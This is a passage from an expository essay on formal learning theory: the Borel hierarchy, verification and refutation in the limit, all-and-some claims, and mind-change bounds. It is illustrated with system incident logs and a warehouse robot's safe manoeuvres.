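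Dale measures this risk by "surprise", the proportion of possible records of the examined runs that conflict with the claim. It is zero for the auditor's odd-numbered logs. For the claim "between one and three incidents", ten runs have 1,024 possible records, of which 176 contain at most three incidents and fit the claim. The other 848 conflict with it, so its surprise is about 83 per cent whichever ten runs she picks. Dale proves that such a guarantee, independent of the order of examination, exists exactly when there is a limit to how many runs can show every possible pattern without contradicting the claim. This limit is the claim's VC dimension, which is three here. Surprise doesn't weight records by their probability, so a claim that survives a surprising test may still be unlikely to be true. An auditor who can choose which logs to read can more easily remedy the problem by opening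 an even-numbered one.

Unlike Popper, learning theorists don't use any of these properties to separate science from non-science. *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses* notes that many pressing scientific hypotheses, especially those about causes, are neither falsifiable nor verifiable, and that this doesn't make them unscientific.

### How assumptions change a claim's class

Information states contain only streams in K, so a claim can change class when the evaluator assumes more. The ornithologist could settle her question in a hundred observations if she knew that any non-black raven would appear by then. "No incident will ever occur" becomes clopen if the evaluator knows that the first incident, if there is one, will come within 1,000 runs.

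Her certainty after 1,000 clean runs comes entirely from the assumption. Among the streams that begin with 1,000 clean runs, the assumption and the conclusion that "no incident will ever occur" are each true only on the all-zero stream. So she has exactly as much reason to believe the conclusion as to believe the assumption. A first incident at run 1,001 would still refute the assumption.

An assumption may change the class of one claim but not another. With no restriction on K, "the system runs cleanly until run 500 and fails on every run from then on" is refutable but not verifiable, since a clean run may always follow. If we assume that the system either never fails or, once it has failed, fails on every later run, the claim becomes decidable, because a first failure at run 500 entails it and any other record of the first 500 runs refutes it. "No incident will ever occur" remains only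 refutable, because the first failure may still come later. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the same point about Nelson Goodman's "grue" emeralds, which are green if examined before a certain time and blue otherwise. "All emeralds are grue" is decidable if the only alternatives are that all emeralds are green or that they change colour at some other time.

Additional assumptions keep verifiable claims verifiable and refutable claims refutable, because they only remove streams from each information state. They can still remove critical tests. "No incident will ever occur" is always falsifiable when K is unrestricted, but not under the 1,000-run assumption, because after 1,000 clean runs no further observation could refute it. Dale proves similarly that if an inquiry must end after a fixed number of observations, no claim that is true on at least one possible record is always falsifiable.

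## Claims that can be settled only in the limit

Schulte and Juhl turn the question of whether there are only finitely many types of elementary particle into a problem about data streams. They imagine an annual report that reads 1 if physicists discovered a new type that year and 0 if they did not. No finite series of reports entails or contradicts the claim that the list of types is finite, or the opposite claim that new types will keep turning up for ever. After a century of 0s, next year's report may still be a 1, and after a century of 1s, the latest discovery may have been the last.

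"Only finitely many incidents will occur" and "incidents will recur for ever" have this structure too. Finite data can neither verify nor refute either claim, and neither has a critical test. The claims differ in the limit, because an evaluator can follow a method that settles on "true" exactly when only finitely many incidents occur, but no method settles on "true" exactly when incidents recur for ever.

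### The second level of the Borel hierarchy

There are only finitely many incidents exactly when there are at most 0, or at most 1, or at most 2, and so on. Each of these sub-claims is closed, because one incident too many refutes it. If Cₙ is the set of streams with at most n incidents, the whole claim is the union

C₀ ∪ C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ …

The union is countable, which means that we can list the sets in it one after another. A countable union of closed sets is called a Σ₂ set. The negation, "incidents recur for ever", means that there are more than 0 incidents, more than 1, more than 2, and so on without end. It is therefore a countable intersection of open sets, called a Π₂ set. A set that is both Σ₂ and Π₂ is Δ₂.

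These classes form the second level of the Borel hierarchy. The first level consists of the open sets (Σ₁), the closed sets (Π₁) and the clopen sets (Δ₁), and each further level is built from countable unions and intersections of sets from the level below. Every open or closed set of data streams is also Δ₂. "An incident will occur", for example, is the union of the closed claims "the first incident will occur at run n". Kelly showed that the classes in the hierarchy match the grades of success an inquirer can achieve.

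**Theorem.** A hypothesis is verifiable in the limit if and only if it is Σ₂, refutable in the limit if and only if it is Π₂, and decidable in the limit if and only if it is Δ₂.

### From a list of sub-claims to a method

Suppose an evaluator wants to verify in the limit that there will be only finitely many incidents. She lists the sub-claims "at most 0 incidents", "at most 1", "at most 2" and so on. After each run, she finds the first sub-claim that her data have not refuted. She outputs "true" if it is the same one as before the run, and "false" if she has had to move down the list. For a system with incidents at runs 2 and 5, her first eight verdicts are as follows.

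| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First unrefuted sub-claim: at most … | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Verdict | true | false | true | true | false | true | true | true |

If no third incident ever occurs, she stays at "at most 2" and outputs "true" from run 6 onwards. Her verdicts match those of the ornithologist who said "true" after each black raven and "false" after each non-black one, but the list method works for any Σ₂ claim.

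To see why the recipe works, suppose that the claim is true, and let Cₖ be the first true sub-claim on the list. The k sub-claims before it are false and closed, so the data eventually refute each of them. After the last of these refutations, she never moves again. If the claim is false, every sub-claim is false, so she has to abandon each one she reaches and outputs "false" infinitely often. (In some problems a finite record refutes all the sub-claims at once, and she then outputs "false" for good.)

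The evaluator could also announce the sub-claim, such as "at most 2 incidents", which is more useful to an operator than "finitely many" and just as provisional. Genin defines verification in the limit this way, requiring the method to settle on one particular version of the hypothesis if and only if the hypothesis is true.

Conversely, if some method δ converges to "true" exactly when H is true, then H is Σ₂. To prove this, let Dₙ be the set of streams on which δ outputs "true" at run n and at every later run. H is true on a stream exactly when the stream belongs to some Dₙ, so H is the union of these sets. Each Dₙ is closed, because on any stream outside it δ gives a different verdict at some run m ≥ n, and the first m observations show this. Hence H is Σ₂. The proof applies even if δ is an expert's unexplained hunches, since any later verdict other than "true" would refute the claim that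 she has already given her last one.

Applying both halves to the negation of H gives the part of the theorem about refutation in the limit.

### Why no method can settle on "for ever"

Suppose a method δ is meant to converge to "for ever" exactly when incidents recur for ever. An adversary who watches δ's verdicts and chooses the result of each run can construct a stream on which δ fails.

1. She makes the next run an incident, and keeps producing incidents until δ outputs "for ever". If δ never does, incidents recur for ever and δ has failed to converge to the right answer.
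2. She then produces clean runs until δ outputs something else. If it never does, the incidents have stopped while δ has settled on "for ever", so it has failed again.
3. She goes back to step 1 and repeats the procedure without end.

If neither step ever stalls, incidents recur for ever, because each pass through step 1 adds at least one. But δ never settles on the verdict "for ever", because its output changes from that verdict at the end of each pass through step 2. So in every case, δ fails on some stream.

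For example, an evaluator might say "for ever" as long as there has been an incident in the last 100 runs. The adversary produces an incident at run 1 and then clean runs. At run 101 the evaluator withdraws her verdict, and at run 102 the adversary produces another incident. If the adversary keeps producing one incident every 101 runs, the evaluator never stops changing her mind. Looking back over 1,000 runs would not help her, because the adversary could produce an incident every 1,001 runs. If she lengthened the window after each mistake, the adversary would only have to wait longer each time.

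The adversary is a device for constructing a stream, and such a stream can occur without anyone trying to fool the evaluator. The argument doesn't show that such a stream is likely. The argument also depends on what the evaluator assumes. If she knew that recurring incidents would never be more than 100 clean runs apart, 101 clean runs in a row would refute the claim that incidents recur for ever.

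Without such an assumption, "incidents recur for ever" is Π₂ but not Σ₂, and "only finitely many incidents occur" is Σ₂ but not Π₂, so neither is decidable in the limit. An evaluator can use a method that guarantees that, if incidents have ended, she will eventually conclude that they have and never retract it. No method with this guarantee can also guarantee that, if incidents recur for ever, she will eventually settle on that conclusion.

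### The swans, and what the inquirer assumes about them

A claim is decidable in the limit when both it and its negation are Σ₂. The inquirer makes a single list of their closed sub-claims, alternating between the two sides. She then finds the first sub-claim on the list that the data have not refuted and conjectures the side it came from. Only one side has a true sub-claim, so she eventually settles on the correct side.

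In the swan problem from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the rival hypotheses are that all but finitely many swans are white and that all but finitely many are black. If any sequence of colours may occur, neither is decidable in the limit. The first means that only finitely many swans are black, so the adversary argument applies with black swans in place of incidents.

If an ornithologist assumes that one of the two hypotheses is true, however, the negation of "all but finitely many are white" becomes "all but finitely many are black" instead of "black swans recur for ever". This negation is also Σ₂, because it is the union of "at most 0 are white", "at most 1 is white" and so on. The question is now decidable in the limit, although neither hypothesis is refutable.

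Her merged list runs "at most 0 black, at most 0 white, at most 1 black, at most 1 white" and so on. Working through it amounts to conjecturing that the colour she has seen more often is the normal one, and favouring white in a tie. After 100 white swans and 50 black ones, she conjectures that all but finitely many are white. If every later swan is black, she reverses her conjecture at the 51st of them. Under the encyclopedia's rule of switching only when the rival colour exceeds 70 per cent, she would wait until the 184th. That rule is slower to correct a mistake, but it avoids a reversal every time the lead changes in a nearly even count.

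Both rules depend entirely on the assumption. Suppose it is false and the colours alternate for ever, starting with a black swan. The majority rule then changes its answer at every bird, which might make the ornithologist suspicious, but the 70 per cent rule settles permanently on the false answer "all but finitely many are black".

*Review of Kevin Kelly, The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* objects that Kelly's logic of inquiry leaves out the investigation of background assumptions, which other scientists often consider important. Kelly takes no side on whether such assumptions are true, and asks only whether any method could be reliable if they were. The review suggests a reply on his behalf, that another scientist who doesn't make the assumptions can investigate them. In the swan example, this second scientist could only partly succeed. The assumption that one colour eventually takes over is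 Σ₂, so she could verify it in the limit but not decide it in the limit. An adversary could show her white swans until she accepted it, alternate the colours until she rejected it, and keep repeating this.

Genin calls Σ₂ claims research programmes, because scientists have to add assumptions to such a broad idea before they can test it. He notes that a claim is decidable in the limit only if it and its negation are both research programmes, and he thinks this explains why science typically focuses on competitions between two of them. The theorem does not seem enough to establish this explanation. It shows that inquirers can resolve such a competition if they may ignore all other possibilities, but not that scientists ignore them for that reason.

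### Questions with many answers

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, if a question has finitely or countably many possible answers, some method is guaranteed to settle on the right one exactly when each answer is a countable disjunction of refutable claims, that is, Σ₂.

Suppose an evaluator asks how many incidents there will be in total. If the possible answers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, she can report the number so far, and her answer will eventually be correct and stay correct. If "infinitely many" is also a possible answer, no method is guaranteed to succeed, because that answer isn't Σ₂. She could still verify each finite answer in the limit, but the question is solvable only if every possible answer is Σ₂.

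"Exactly two incidents" is the conjunction of "at least two", which is open, and "at most two", which is closed. Like "exactly one raven is non-black", it is itself neither open nor closed. Topologists call the intersection of an open set and a closed set locally closed. If such a claim is true, then after some point the data would refute it if it were false. Here that point is the second incident, after which a third would refute the claim.

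Genin argues that specific scientific laws typically have this form. His example is a quadratic law, Y = αX² + βX, which scientists test with inexact measurements. They can't verify it, because a cubic law with a tiny cubic term would fit the same measurements. They can't be sure of refuting it if the true law is a straight line, because a flat enough parabola would always fit. But if the quadratic law is true, precise enough measurements will eventually rule out every straight line, and from then on the law is refutable.

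In *On the Solvability of Inductive Problems* (2016), Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets used locally closed sets to extend Kelly's theorems from data streams to more general kinds of evidence. They proved that a hypothesis is verifiable in the limit exactly when it is a countable union of locally closed sets. Genin and Kelly point out that closed sets are enough if the topology comes from a measure of distance, as the usual topology on data streams does.

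A claim that is verifiable in the limit is not always a union of closed sets. Suppose an evaluator has no dated log and will hear only that a fault has occurred, if one has, so the only two possibilities are fault and no fault. The claim that a fault occurs is verifiable, and therefore verifiable in the limit. But the only closed set containing the fault possibility also contains the no-fault possibility, because hearing nothing never rules out a later fault. No union of closed sets therefore equals the claim. With a dated log, she could have divided the claim into "the first fault is at run 1", "the first fault is at run 2" and so on. Pauly (2014), in *The Descriptive Theory of Represented Spaces*, credits Victor Selivanov with discovering that the usual definition of the Borel hierarchy needs a slight change outside the standard spaces.

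The proof by Baltag and colleagues resembles the adversary argument. Suppose a method verifies H in the limit, and consider a possibility in which H is true. After some finite body of true data, the method must always accept H, whatever further true data it receives. Otherwise, we could extend any finite body of true data to a point where the method does not accept H, add the next item from a complete record, and repeat. This would produce a complete and accurate record on which the method never settles on H. For each finite body of data, the possibilities in which it has this effect form a locally closed set. There are only countably many finite bodies of data, so H is a countable union of locally closed sets.

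They showed that a question with many answers is solvable exactly when we can divide its answers into countably many mutually exclusive, locally closed parts. For instance, "only finitely many incidents" divides into "exactly 0", "exactly 1" and so on. "At most 0", "at most 1" and so on would not work, because they overlap.

Dividing the answers can matter to an inquirer who forms beliefs by ranking possibilities. Baltag and colleagues give an abstract example, which they credit to Genin, and a machine can illustrate it. The machine is visibly either make A or make B. An inspector has predicted that it will never break down if it is an A but will eventually break down if it is a B. The question is whether his prediction is correct.

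Suppose we rank possibilities by plausibility and always believe the most plausible one that fits the data. We reach the right answer about the inspector in all four cases if we rank the machine's possible futures and believe that it will never break down until it does. Ranking the answers "right" and "wrong" instead doesn't work. If we rank "right" first and the machine is a B that never breaks down, the inspector was wrong, but a breakdown always remains possible, so we go on believing that he was right. If we rank "wrong" first, we make the opposite mistake with an A that never breaks down. If we rank the two answers equally, we never settle on either in these two cases.

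Baltag and colleagues proved that this kind of ranking, with a suitable division of the answers, can solve every solvable problem. Some problems require a ranking in which every possibility is less plausible than some other. An inquirer who uses such a ranking may hold beliefs that cannot all be true together, although any finite number of them can be.

### Limiting frequencies and gradual verification

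Operators often care more about how frequent incidents are than about whether they ever stop. Let fₙ be the proportion of the first n runs that had an incident. The claim "in the long run, 1 per cent of runs have an incident" means that fₙ approaches 0.01. That is, for every positive margin, there is a run after which fₙ stays within that margin of 0.01.

For any one margin, this is a Σ₂ claim, because "fₙ stays within the margin from run N onwards" is closed for each N, and there are countably many values of N. We only need to check the margins 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, so the full claim is a countable intersection of Σ₂ sets, which makes it Π₃, one level up.

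The claim that the long-run frequency is 1 per cent does not belong on the second level, because it can be neither verified nor refuted in the limit. An adversary can defeat any method meant to verify it. She keeps the frequency at 1 per cent until the method outputs "true", then aims for a slightly different frequency until it outputs something else, and repeats this with ever smaller departures. The overall frequency still approaches 1 per cent, so the claim is true, but the method never settles on "true". She can also defeat any method meant to refute the claim by swinging the frequency between 1 and 50 per cent, waiting near 1 per cent each time until the method stops outputting "false". The frequency then has no limit, so the claim is false, but the method never settles on "false".

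In *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry*, Kelly describes a weaker kind of success for such cases. A method verifies a hypothesis gradually if it outputs numbers between 0 and 1 that approach 1 exactly when the hypothesis is true. For the 1 per cent claim, an evaluator can output

1 − |fₙ − 0.01|.

This approaches 1 exactly when fₙ approaches 0.01. Kelly proved that the gradually verifiable hypotheses are exactly the Π₃ sets. One direction follows from the definition, since "the outputs approach 1" has the same form as "fₙ approaches 0.01". For the other direction, suppose H is the conjunction of the Σ₂ claims S₁, S₂ and so on. For each claim, the evaluator uses a method that verifies it in the limit. After n runs, she checks the first n methods in order and counts how many output "true" before one doesn't. If the count is m, she outputs 1 − 1/(m + 1). If H is true, each method eventually settles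 on "true", so m grows without limit. If some Sₖ is false, m falls below k infinitely often, so the outputs can't approach 1.

Only the outputs' approach to 1 indicates that the hypothesis is true, and an evaluator never observes the whole of it. A single output of 0.99 isn't the probability that the hypothesis is true, and the next thousand outputs may all be lower. In the frequency example, an evaluator who sees no incidents would output 0.99 forever, although the true frequency is then 0 and the claim is false.

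Gradual methods also offer no advantage when the goal is to get the right answer whether the hypothesis is true or false. If a method's outputs approached 1 whenever the hypothesis was true and 0 whenever it was false, rounding them to the nearest whole number would decide the question in the limit.

A system's incident rate can fall towards zero even if incidents never stop. Suppose incidents occur only at runs whose numbers are squares (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on). There are 100 incidents in the first 10,000 runs and 1,000 in the first 1,000,000, so the share of runs with an incident falls from 1 to 0.1 per cent. This share approaches zero, but incidents continue for ever because there are infinitely many squares.

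### Recurrence and persistence in programs

Computer scientists reached the same classification because they had to specify how programs that run indefinitely, such as operating systems, should behave. Alpern and Schneider's division into safety properties, which are closed, and liveness properties, which are dense, was too coarse for some purposes. Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli, in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (1990), sorted properties by the pattern in which a condition holds over time. The table gives four of their classes, where p is any condition checkable from the run so far.

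| Class | Pattern | Borel class | What an observer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | p holds at every step | Π₁ | refute it |
| Guarantee | p holds at some step | Σ₁ | verify it |
| Persistence | from some step onwards, p always holds | Σ₂ | verify it in the limit |
| Recurrence | p holds again and again without end | Π₂ | refute it in the limit |

"The server eventually stops crashing" is a persistence property, and "every waiting process gets another turn" is a recurrence property. Both are liveness properties in Alpern and Schneider's sense, since no finite log could refute either, but the difference between them matters to anyone monitoring the server. A method can settle on "true" if and only if the crashes stop, but the adversary argument shows that no method can do the same for the waiting processes.

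Manna and Pnueli's hierarchy also includes obligations, which combine a finite number of safety and guarantee properties with "and", "or" and "not". "Exactly two crashes" is an obligation. Each obligation can be decided in the limit by a method that reverses its answer at most a fixed number of times.

Software engineers, unlike the ornithologist, can read the program. They may be able to prove from its code that every waiting process gets another turn, which nobody could establish by watching it run. The Borel class of a property limits what someone can learn from the record of a program's behaviour, and a proof from the code uses different evidence. Engineers who have only the log can replace a persistence property with one of its closed sub-claims. For example, "the server never crashes after run 1,000" is stronger than "the server eventually stops crashing", and a single crash after that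 run would refute it.

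## Claims that every situation admits a safe action

The claim "For every metal there is an acid that dissolves it" covers every metal but doesn't specify which acid dissolves each one. A chemist who dissolves zinc has checked only one metal. If fifty acids fail to dissolve gold, another still might. One success therefore can't verify the claim, and no failed search can refute it. The philosopher J. W. N. Watkins called claims of this form "all-and-some" statements in *Between Analytic and Empirical* (1957). In symbols, they are written (∀x)(∃y) R(x, y), or "for every x there is a y that stands in the relation R to it".

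"Every situation admits a safe action" has the same form. A developer might require this claim to be true as a minimum condition for using a robot or a software agent, because otherwise there is some situation in which the system can't avoid harm. Even if the claim is true, the system may still choose an unsafe action.

To test the claim, an evaluator must be able to return to a situation and try a different action, as she can in a simulator. If she saw only one action in each situation, even the complete record might not settle whether another would have been safe. We therefore assume that she can list the situations and the actions, that she can try any action in any situation, and that she eventually tries every pair. We also assume that there are infinitely many situations.

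### Four variants

| Claim | Borel class | What an evaluator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Every situation admits a safe action from a known, finite list | Π₁ | refute it |
| Every situation admits a safe action; actions are unlimited and every test finishes | Π₂ | refute it in the limit |
| Every situation admits a safe action; actions are unlimited and "safe" means that no harm ever follows | Π₃ | verify it gradually |
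| One policy is safe in every situation; the list of policies is unlimited and every test finishes | Σ₂ | verify it in the limit |

When the list of actions is finite, the claim that every situation admits a safe action is refutable. For a single situation, the claim is that action 1 is safe, or action 2 is safe, and so on. Each of these sub-claims is refutable, because observing harm from that action refutes it, and a finite disjunction of refutable claims is refutable. The whole claim is the conjunction of these disjunctions over all situations, and any conjunction of refutable claims is refutable. This holds both when each test finishes and when "safe" means that no harm ever follows.

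If the available actions are unlimited and every test finishes, the claim is verifiable for a single situation, because finding one safe action establishes it. Over infinitely many situations, the claim is a countable intersection of open sets, which is Π₂. To refute it in the limit, the evaluator keeps track of the earliest situation on her list for which she knows no safe action. She says "true" when she has just found one there and moved on, and "false" otherwise. If some situation has no safe action, she eventually reaches the first such situation and says "false" forever after. If every situation has one, she keeps moving on and never settles on "false".

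No method can verify this claim in the limit, because an adversary can use the same strategy as with recurring incidents. The adversary reports only failures until the method outputs something other than "true", then lets an untried action succeed in situation 1. The adversary then repeats both steps for situation 2, and so on.

The claim about metals is also Π₂, although its tests may never finish. As Watkins points out, a lump of sugar that fails to dissolve in a glass of water doesn't show that sugar is insoluble in water. The derivation requires only that a success can be observed after a finite time, as dissolving can.

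If there are unlimited actions and a safe action is one that never leads to harm, observation can never establish that an action is safe, because one that has been harmless so far may still lead to harm. For a single situation, "some action never leads to harm" is a countable union of closed sets, so it is Σ₂. The conjunction over all situations is Π₃. The adversary just described still defeats any method for verifying this conjunction in the limit, because the possibilities include those in which any harm comes immediately.

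Another adversary defeats any method for refuting the claim in the limit. She gives every situation but one a harmless action. In the remaining situation, she keeps the first action harmless until the method outputs something other than "false", then lets it cause harm, and repeats this with the second action, the third and so on. If the method settles on "false", the current action never does harm, so the claim is true and the method is wrong. Otherwise every action in that situation eventually does harm, so the claim is false, but the method never settles on "false". The evaluator's best guarantee is a gradual method, whose outputs approach 1 exactly when the claim is true.

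**One policy for every situation.** A policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation. "This policy is safe in every situation" is refutable, because one harmful outcome would show it to be false. "Some policy on the list is safe in every situation" is therefore a countable union of closed sets, which is Σ₂. To verify it in the limit, the evaluator stays with the first policy on her list that she has not refuted. The claim would still be Σ₂ if "safe" meant that no harm ever follows. It would be in a higher class if safety required the system to reach a safe stop eventually, with no deadline, because no finite record could then refute any policy.

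This variant depends on being able to list the policies, as we can list all computer programs. If any assignment of actions to situations counts as a policy, there are too many to list, and the order of "every" and "some" makes no difference. Whenever each situation has a safe action, assigning each situation its first safe action gives a policy that is safe everywhere. The one-policy claim is therefore stronger only if a policy has to be something that someone could write down.

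### A robot with twenty manoeuvres

Suppose a warehouse robot has 20 manoeuvres, such as braking and reversing. A simulator puts the robot in a situation, runs one manoeuvre for 60 seconds and records whether the robot collides with anything. The same manoeuvre in the same situation always gives the same result. An evaluator tests all 20 manoeuvres in each of 1,000 situations and finds that 19 end in a collision and one does not in every situation. These 19,000 collisions do not refute the claim that every situation admits a safe manoeuvre.

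Refuting the claim would take only 20 collisions, one for each manoeuvre, but all in the same situation. It would also require assuming that the list of manoeuvres is complete. If engineers added a twenty-first manoeuvre, the same 20 collisions would no longer refute the claim.

Whether the claim can be refuted also depends on what counts as an action. If the robot can perform up to three manoeuvres in a row, and each sequence counts as one action, there are 20 + 400 + 8,000 = 8,420 actions. A refutation must then contain 8,420 collisions from one situation. If sequences may have any length, no finite number of collisions is enough, and the claim is Π₂ instead of Π₁.

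The claim that some action is safe can sometimes be refuted even when there are infinitely many actions. Suppose the robot can steer at any angle from 30 degrees left to 30 degrees right, including both extremes, and that for every unsafe angle, the trials eventually rule out a small interval around it. If every angle is unsafe, these intervals together cover the whole range. Because the range is compact, finitely many of them already cover it, so a finite record refutes the claim that some angle is safe. Pauly describes the general principle that, in a suitable compact space, a program can recognise in finite time that a closed set (here, the set of safe angles) is empty. The argument would fail for an action with no upper limit, such as driving any distance away, because finitely many intervals might not cover every distance.

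### Naming a rule or limiting the search

Watkins contrasts "everybody has a mother" with "everybody has a soul-mate somewhere". We know how to look for someone's mother: we trace the person's life back to an umbilical cord. Someone who had started life in a test tube would be a counterexample. We have no directions for finding a soul-mate, so failing to find one doesn't count against the claim. Watkins thinks an all-and-some statement becomes testable when it specifies a place to look that we can search.

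An evaluator can make the safe-action claim refutable by naming a rule that picks the action. For example, one collision after braking would refute "Braking is safe in every situation." She can also limit the search, as in "In every situation, one of the first 100 sequences on the list is safe," which is refuted if all 100 end in collisions in the same situation. The limit may differ between situations as long as she says beforehand how to calculate it. Watkins gives the example of a researcher looking for a cure. Failing to find one doesn't refute the claim that a cure exists, but he can refute the claim that three years of hard research would find one.

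Each repaired claim implies the original, so evidence for a repaired claim also supports the original. The original doesn't imply the repaired claims. If the robot brakes and collides, swerving might still have been safe. The collision refutes the rule that prescribed braking but leaves open whether every situation admits a safe action. The evaluator loses whatever support the rule gave to that claim, and the operator loses an instruction to follow.

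If she names a new rule after each failure, with no limit on replacements, she is testing the claim "some rule on my list is safe in every situation", which is Σ₂ and no longer refutable in general. The same happens if she keeps raising the search limit from 100 to 1,000 to 10,000, since the claim then becomes "some limit is enough for every situation". To keep the claim refutable, she could decide in advance which replacements she will accept and stop after a fixed number.

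### Whether such claims are scientific

Philosophers have disagreed about whether claims that need such repairs belong in science. Carl Hempel objected that Popper's criterion excluded most hypotheses that combine "all" with "some". His example was the claim that every substance is soluble in some solvent, which he thought observations could confirm or disconfirm. Watkins defended Popper, arguing that the hypothesis isn't empirical because it is compatible with every finite set of observations and so makes no observable difference.

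Watkins added that Hempel's own theory of confirmation allowed evidence for the hypothesis but none against it. Hempel replied that Watkins had misread the theory, which allows evidence against any sentence it allows evidence for. Even if Hempel was right, evidence against a hypothesis need not refute it, so his reply doesn't show that the solvent claim is refutable.

Watkins thought such claims were meaningful. "Every substance has a solvent" contradicts "gold is insoluble", which he regarded as a refutable scientific hypothesis, and a meaningless sentence could not contradict a meaningful one. He also thought all-and-some claims could guide research by ruling out certain hypotheses. A scientist who believes that every event has a cause will assume that an apparently uncaused event has a cause nobody has found yet. Watkins called influential claims of this kind "haunted-universe doctrines",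 because someone who watches a house all night and sees no ghost has not shown that the house isn't haunted.

In 1974 Grover Maxwell argued that most scientific laws are irrefutable in this way. However old a man is, he might die next year, so no observation refutes "all men are mortal". Yet people have often corroborated it. Popper replied that such a claim gains indirect support from a stronger, refutable law, such as "all men die before the age of 150". Setting an age limit is the same as limiting a search. But if a man reached 151, few people would become much less confident that he would eventually die, so our confidence in human mortality seems to rest on more than any particular age limit, for instance on what we know about ageing.

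Watkins puts every claim that is neither verifiable nor refutable into one class, which learning theory divides further. He is right that when the number of actions is unlimited, no finite record conflicts with either safe-action claim. But an evaluator who can keep testing can refute the claim whose tests finish in the limit, though not the other claim.

### Logical form and refutability

Watkins's view also entered economics. In 1981 the economist Lawrence Boland relied on it to argue that nobody could refute the assumption that every decision maker maximises something. Mongin (1986), in *Are "All-and-Some" Statements Falsifiable After All?*, gave a counterexample from the theory of consumer choice:

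For every consumer there is a continuous function V that represents her preferences.

The function gives each option a number, and one option's number is at least as high as another's exactly when the consumer regards it as at least as good. Suppose she strictly prefers tea to coffee, regards coffee as at least as good as milk, and regards milk as at least as good as tea. Then V would have to satisfy

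V(tea) > V(coffee) ≥ V(milk) ≥ V(tea),

which is impossible. Her three comparisons exclude infinitely many functions at once, so the claim has a critical test despite its all-and-some form.

The robot example includes another claim whose wording can mislead about its class. "Some assignment of the 20 manoeuvres to situations is safe everywhere" refers to infinitely many assignments, but observing each of the 20 manoeuvres cause a collision in the same situation rules out every assignment.

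Mongin suggests that Watkins's thesis might survive in a restricted form. In all the counterexamples he knew of, "some" refers to functions or other abstract objects, whereas in the usual irrefutable examples it refers to individual things such as acids. He shows that we can replace "there is a function V" with a new symbol for the function, which leaves a sentence whose only quantifier is "for all".

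Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya (2010), in *The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content*, establish an exact connection between form and refutability. They use model theory, the branch of logic that studies which structures make sentences true. They call a theory *falsifiably complete* if, whenever it is false, some finite set of data refutes it. This corresponds to what learning theorists call refutable. Their theorem states that a theory is falsifiably complete exactly when we can express it entirely through axioms of the form

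for all x₁, …, xₙ: not (φ₁ and φ₂ and … and φₘ),

where each φ is a basic fact that an observer could record. In one direction, the proof turns each finite data set that the theory excludes into an axiom saying that those facts never occur together. In the other direction, if an axiom of this form is false, the facts that violate it are a finite data set that refutes the theory.

The claim about the robot's 20 manoeuvres has this form: there is no situation in which manoeuvre 1 causes a collision, manoeuvre 2 causes a collision, and so on up to manoeuvre 20. If the robot had unlimited manoeuvres, we could not write the axiom this way because the list would never end.

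Chambers and colleagues also show that a claim can use only "for all" and still be impossible to refute. For example, no data could refute "Every option is at least as good as every other" if researchers can record only that a person regards one option as at least as good as another, and never that she doesn't. An evaluator would face the same problem if the robot's log recorded only successful manoeuvres, because a missing entry could mean a collision or a manoeuvre that nobody had tried.

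Chambers and colleagues define a theory's empirical content as the least weakening of it that is falsifiably complete. The theory that consumers maximise a utility function has the same empirical content as the theory that they rank all options consistently. The two theories differ on a consumer who always prefers the basket with more bread and looks at the amount of wine only to break ties. If the amounts can vary continuously, no utility function represents her preferences, but no finite set of her choices reveals this. The claim that every situation admits a safe action has no empirical content if actions are unlimited, because after any finite record every situation may still turn out to have a safe action.

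A claim with no empirical content of its own can still add empirical content to another claim. Suppose a developer asserts that every situation admits a safe action and that, whenever one exists, the robot's planner finds one within ten seconds. Together, these claims imply that the planner always succeeds within ten seconds. One failure refutes the combination, although it doesn't show which claim is false. Chambers and colleagues prove that if every claim in a combination is falsifiably complete, the combination has no more content than the claims provide separately.

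In *The Model Theory of Falsification*, Dale (2022) considers it too narrow to require that all of a theory's axioms be universal. He calls a theory falsifiable if it has at least one critical test, even if it also makes claims that no observation could refute. Part of his disagreement with Chambers and colleagues is therefore about which property to study.

Dale's example from physics shows how naming something can make an irrefutable claim refutable. He proves that any finite set of measured positions, velocities and accelerations that fits some smooth motion of particles also fits a motion governed by some Newtonian force, so no such data can refute the general claim that a force law governs the particles. The claim that no force acts on a particular particle is easier to test, because two observed positions determine the straight line on which it must travel, and any later position off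 that line refutes the claim.

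## Counting how often the verdict must be reversed

A method that decides a claim in the limit may reverse its verdict once or a million times before it settles. Putnam proposed counting these reversals in 1965, and learning theorists call them mind changes. A method changes its mind at a run if it gave a verdict after the previous run and now gives a different verdict or a question mark. Moving from a question mark to a verdict doesn't count, because the method had no verdict to withdraw.

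The smallest bound on mind changes that a method can guarantee measures how hard a claim is to decide. Staying within that bound also restricts what an inquirer may conclude from the current data, whereas requiring only eventual convergence does not.

### Three questions about incidents

"No incident will ever occur" needs at most one mind change. The evaluator says "true" until the first incident and "false" from then on. No reliable method can guarantee fewer, because if every run is clean, it must output "true" at some point, and an incident on the next run would then force a change. If she starts with "false", she may need two changes, one to "true" after a long series of clean runs and another back to "false" when an incident occurs.

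Deciding whether exactly two incidents will occur can require two reversals. A method can output "false" until the second incident, then "true" until a third occurs, and "false" from then on. No reliable method can guarantee fewer reversals, because an adversary can present clean runs until the method outputs "false", then two incidents followed by clean runs until it outputs "true", then a third incident and more clean runs until it outputs "false" again.

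Suppose the evaluator knows that there will be at most k incidents and asks how many there will be. If she always reports the number so far, she changes her mind at most k times. An adversary can force k changes by delaying each incident until the method has reported the current total.

*Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge* (2026) treats such numbers as features of inquirers. It models agents with different "switching tolerances", the number of times each is willing to change her mind about a proposition. An evaluator with a tolerance of one could investigate whether an incident will ever occur, but not whether exactly two incidents will occur.

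The hypothesis "only finitely many incidents will occur" can be verified but not decided in the limit, and a method that verifies it may have to change its verdict any number of times. An adversary can alternate clean runs with incidents to make the method retract "true" a million times before she lets the incidents stop and the method settles.

A claim can be decidable in the limit even if there is no bound on the number of times the verdict must be reversed. Suppose the ornithologist knows that all but finitely many swans have the same colour. An adversary can show her white swans until she says "white", then black swans until she says "black", and repeat this for any finite number of rounds before settling on one colour.

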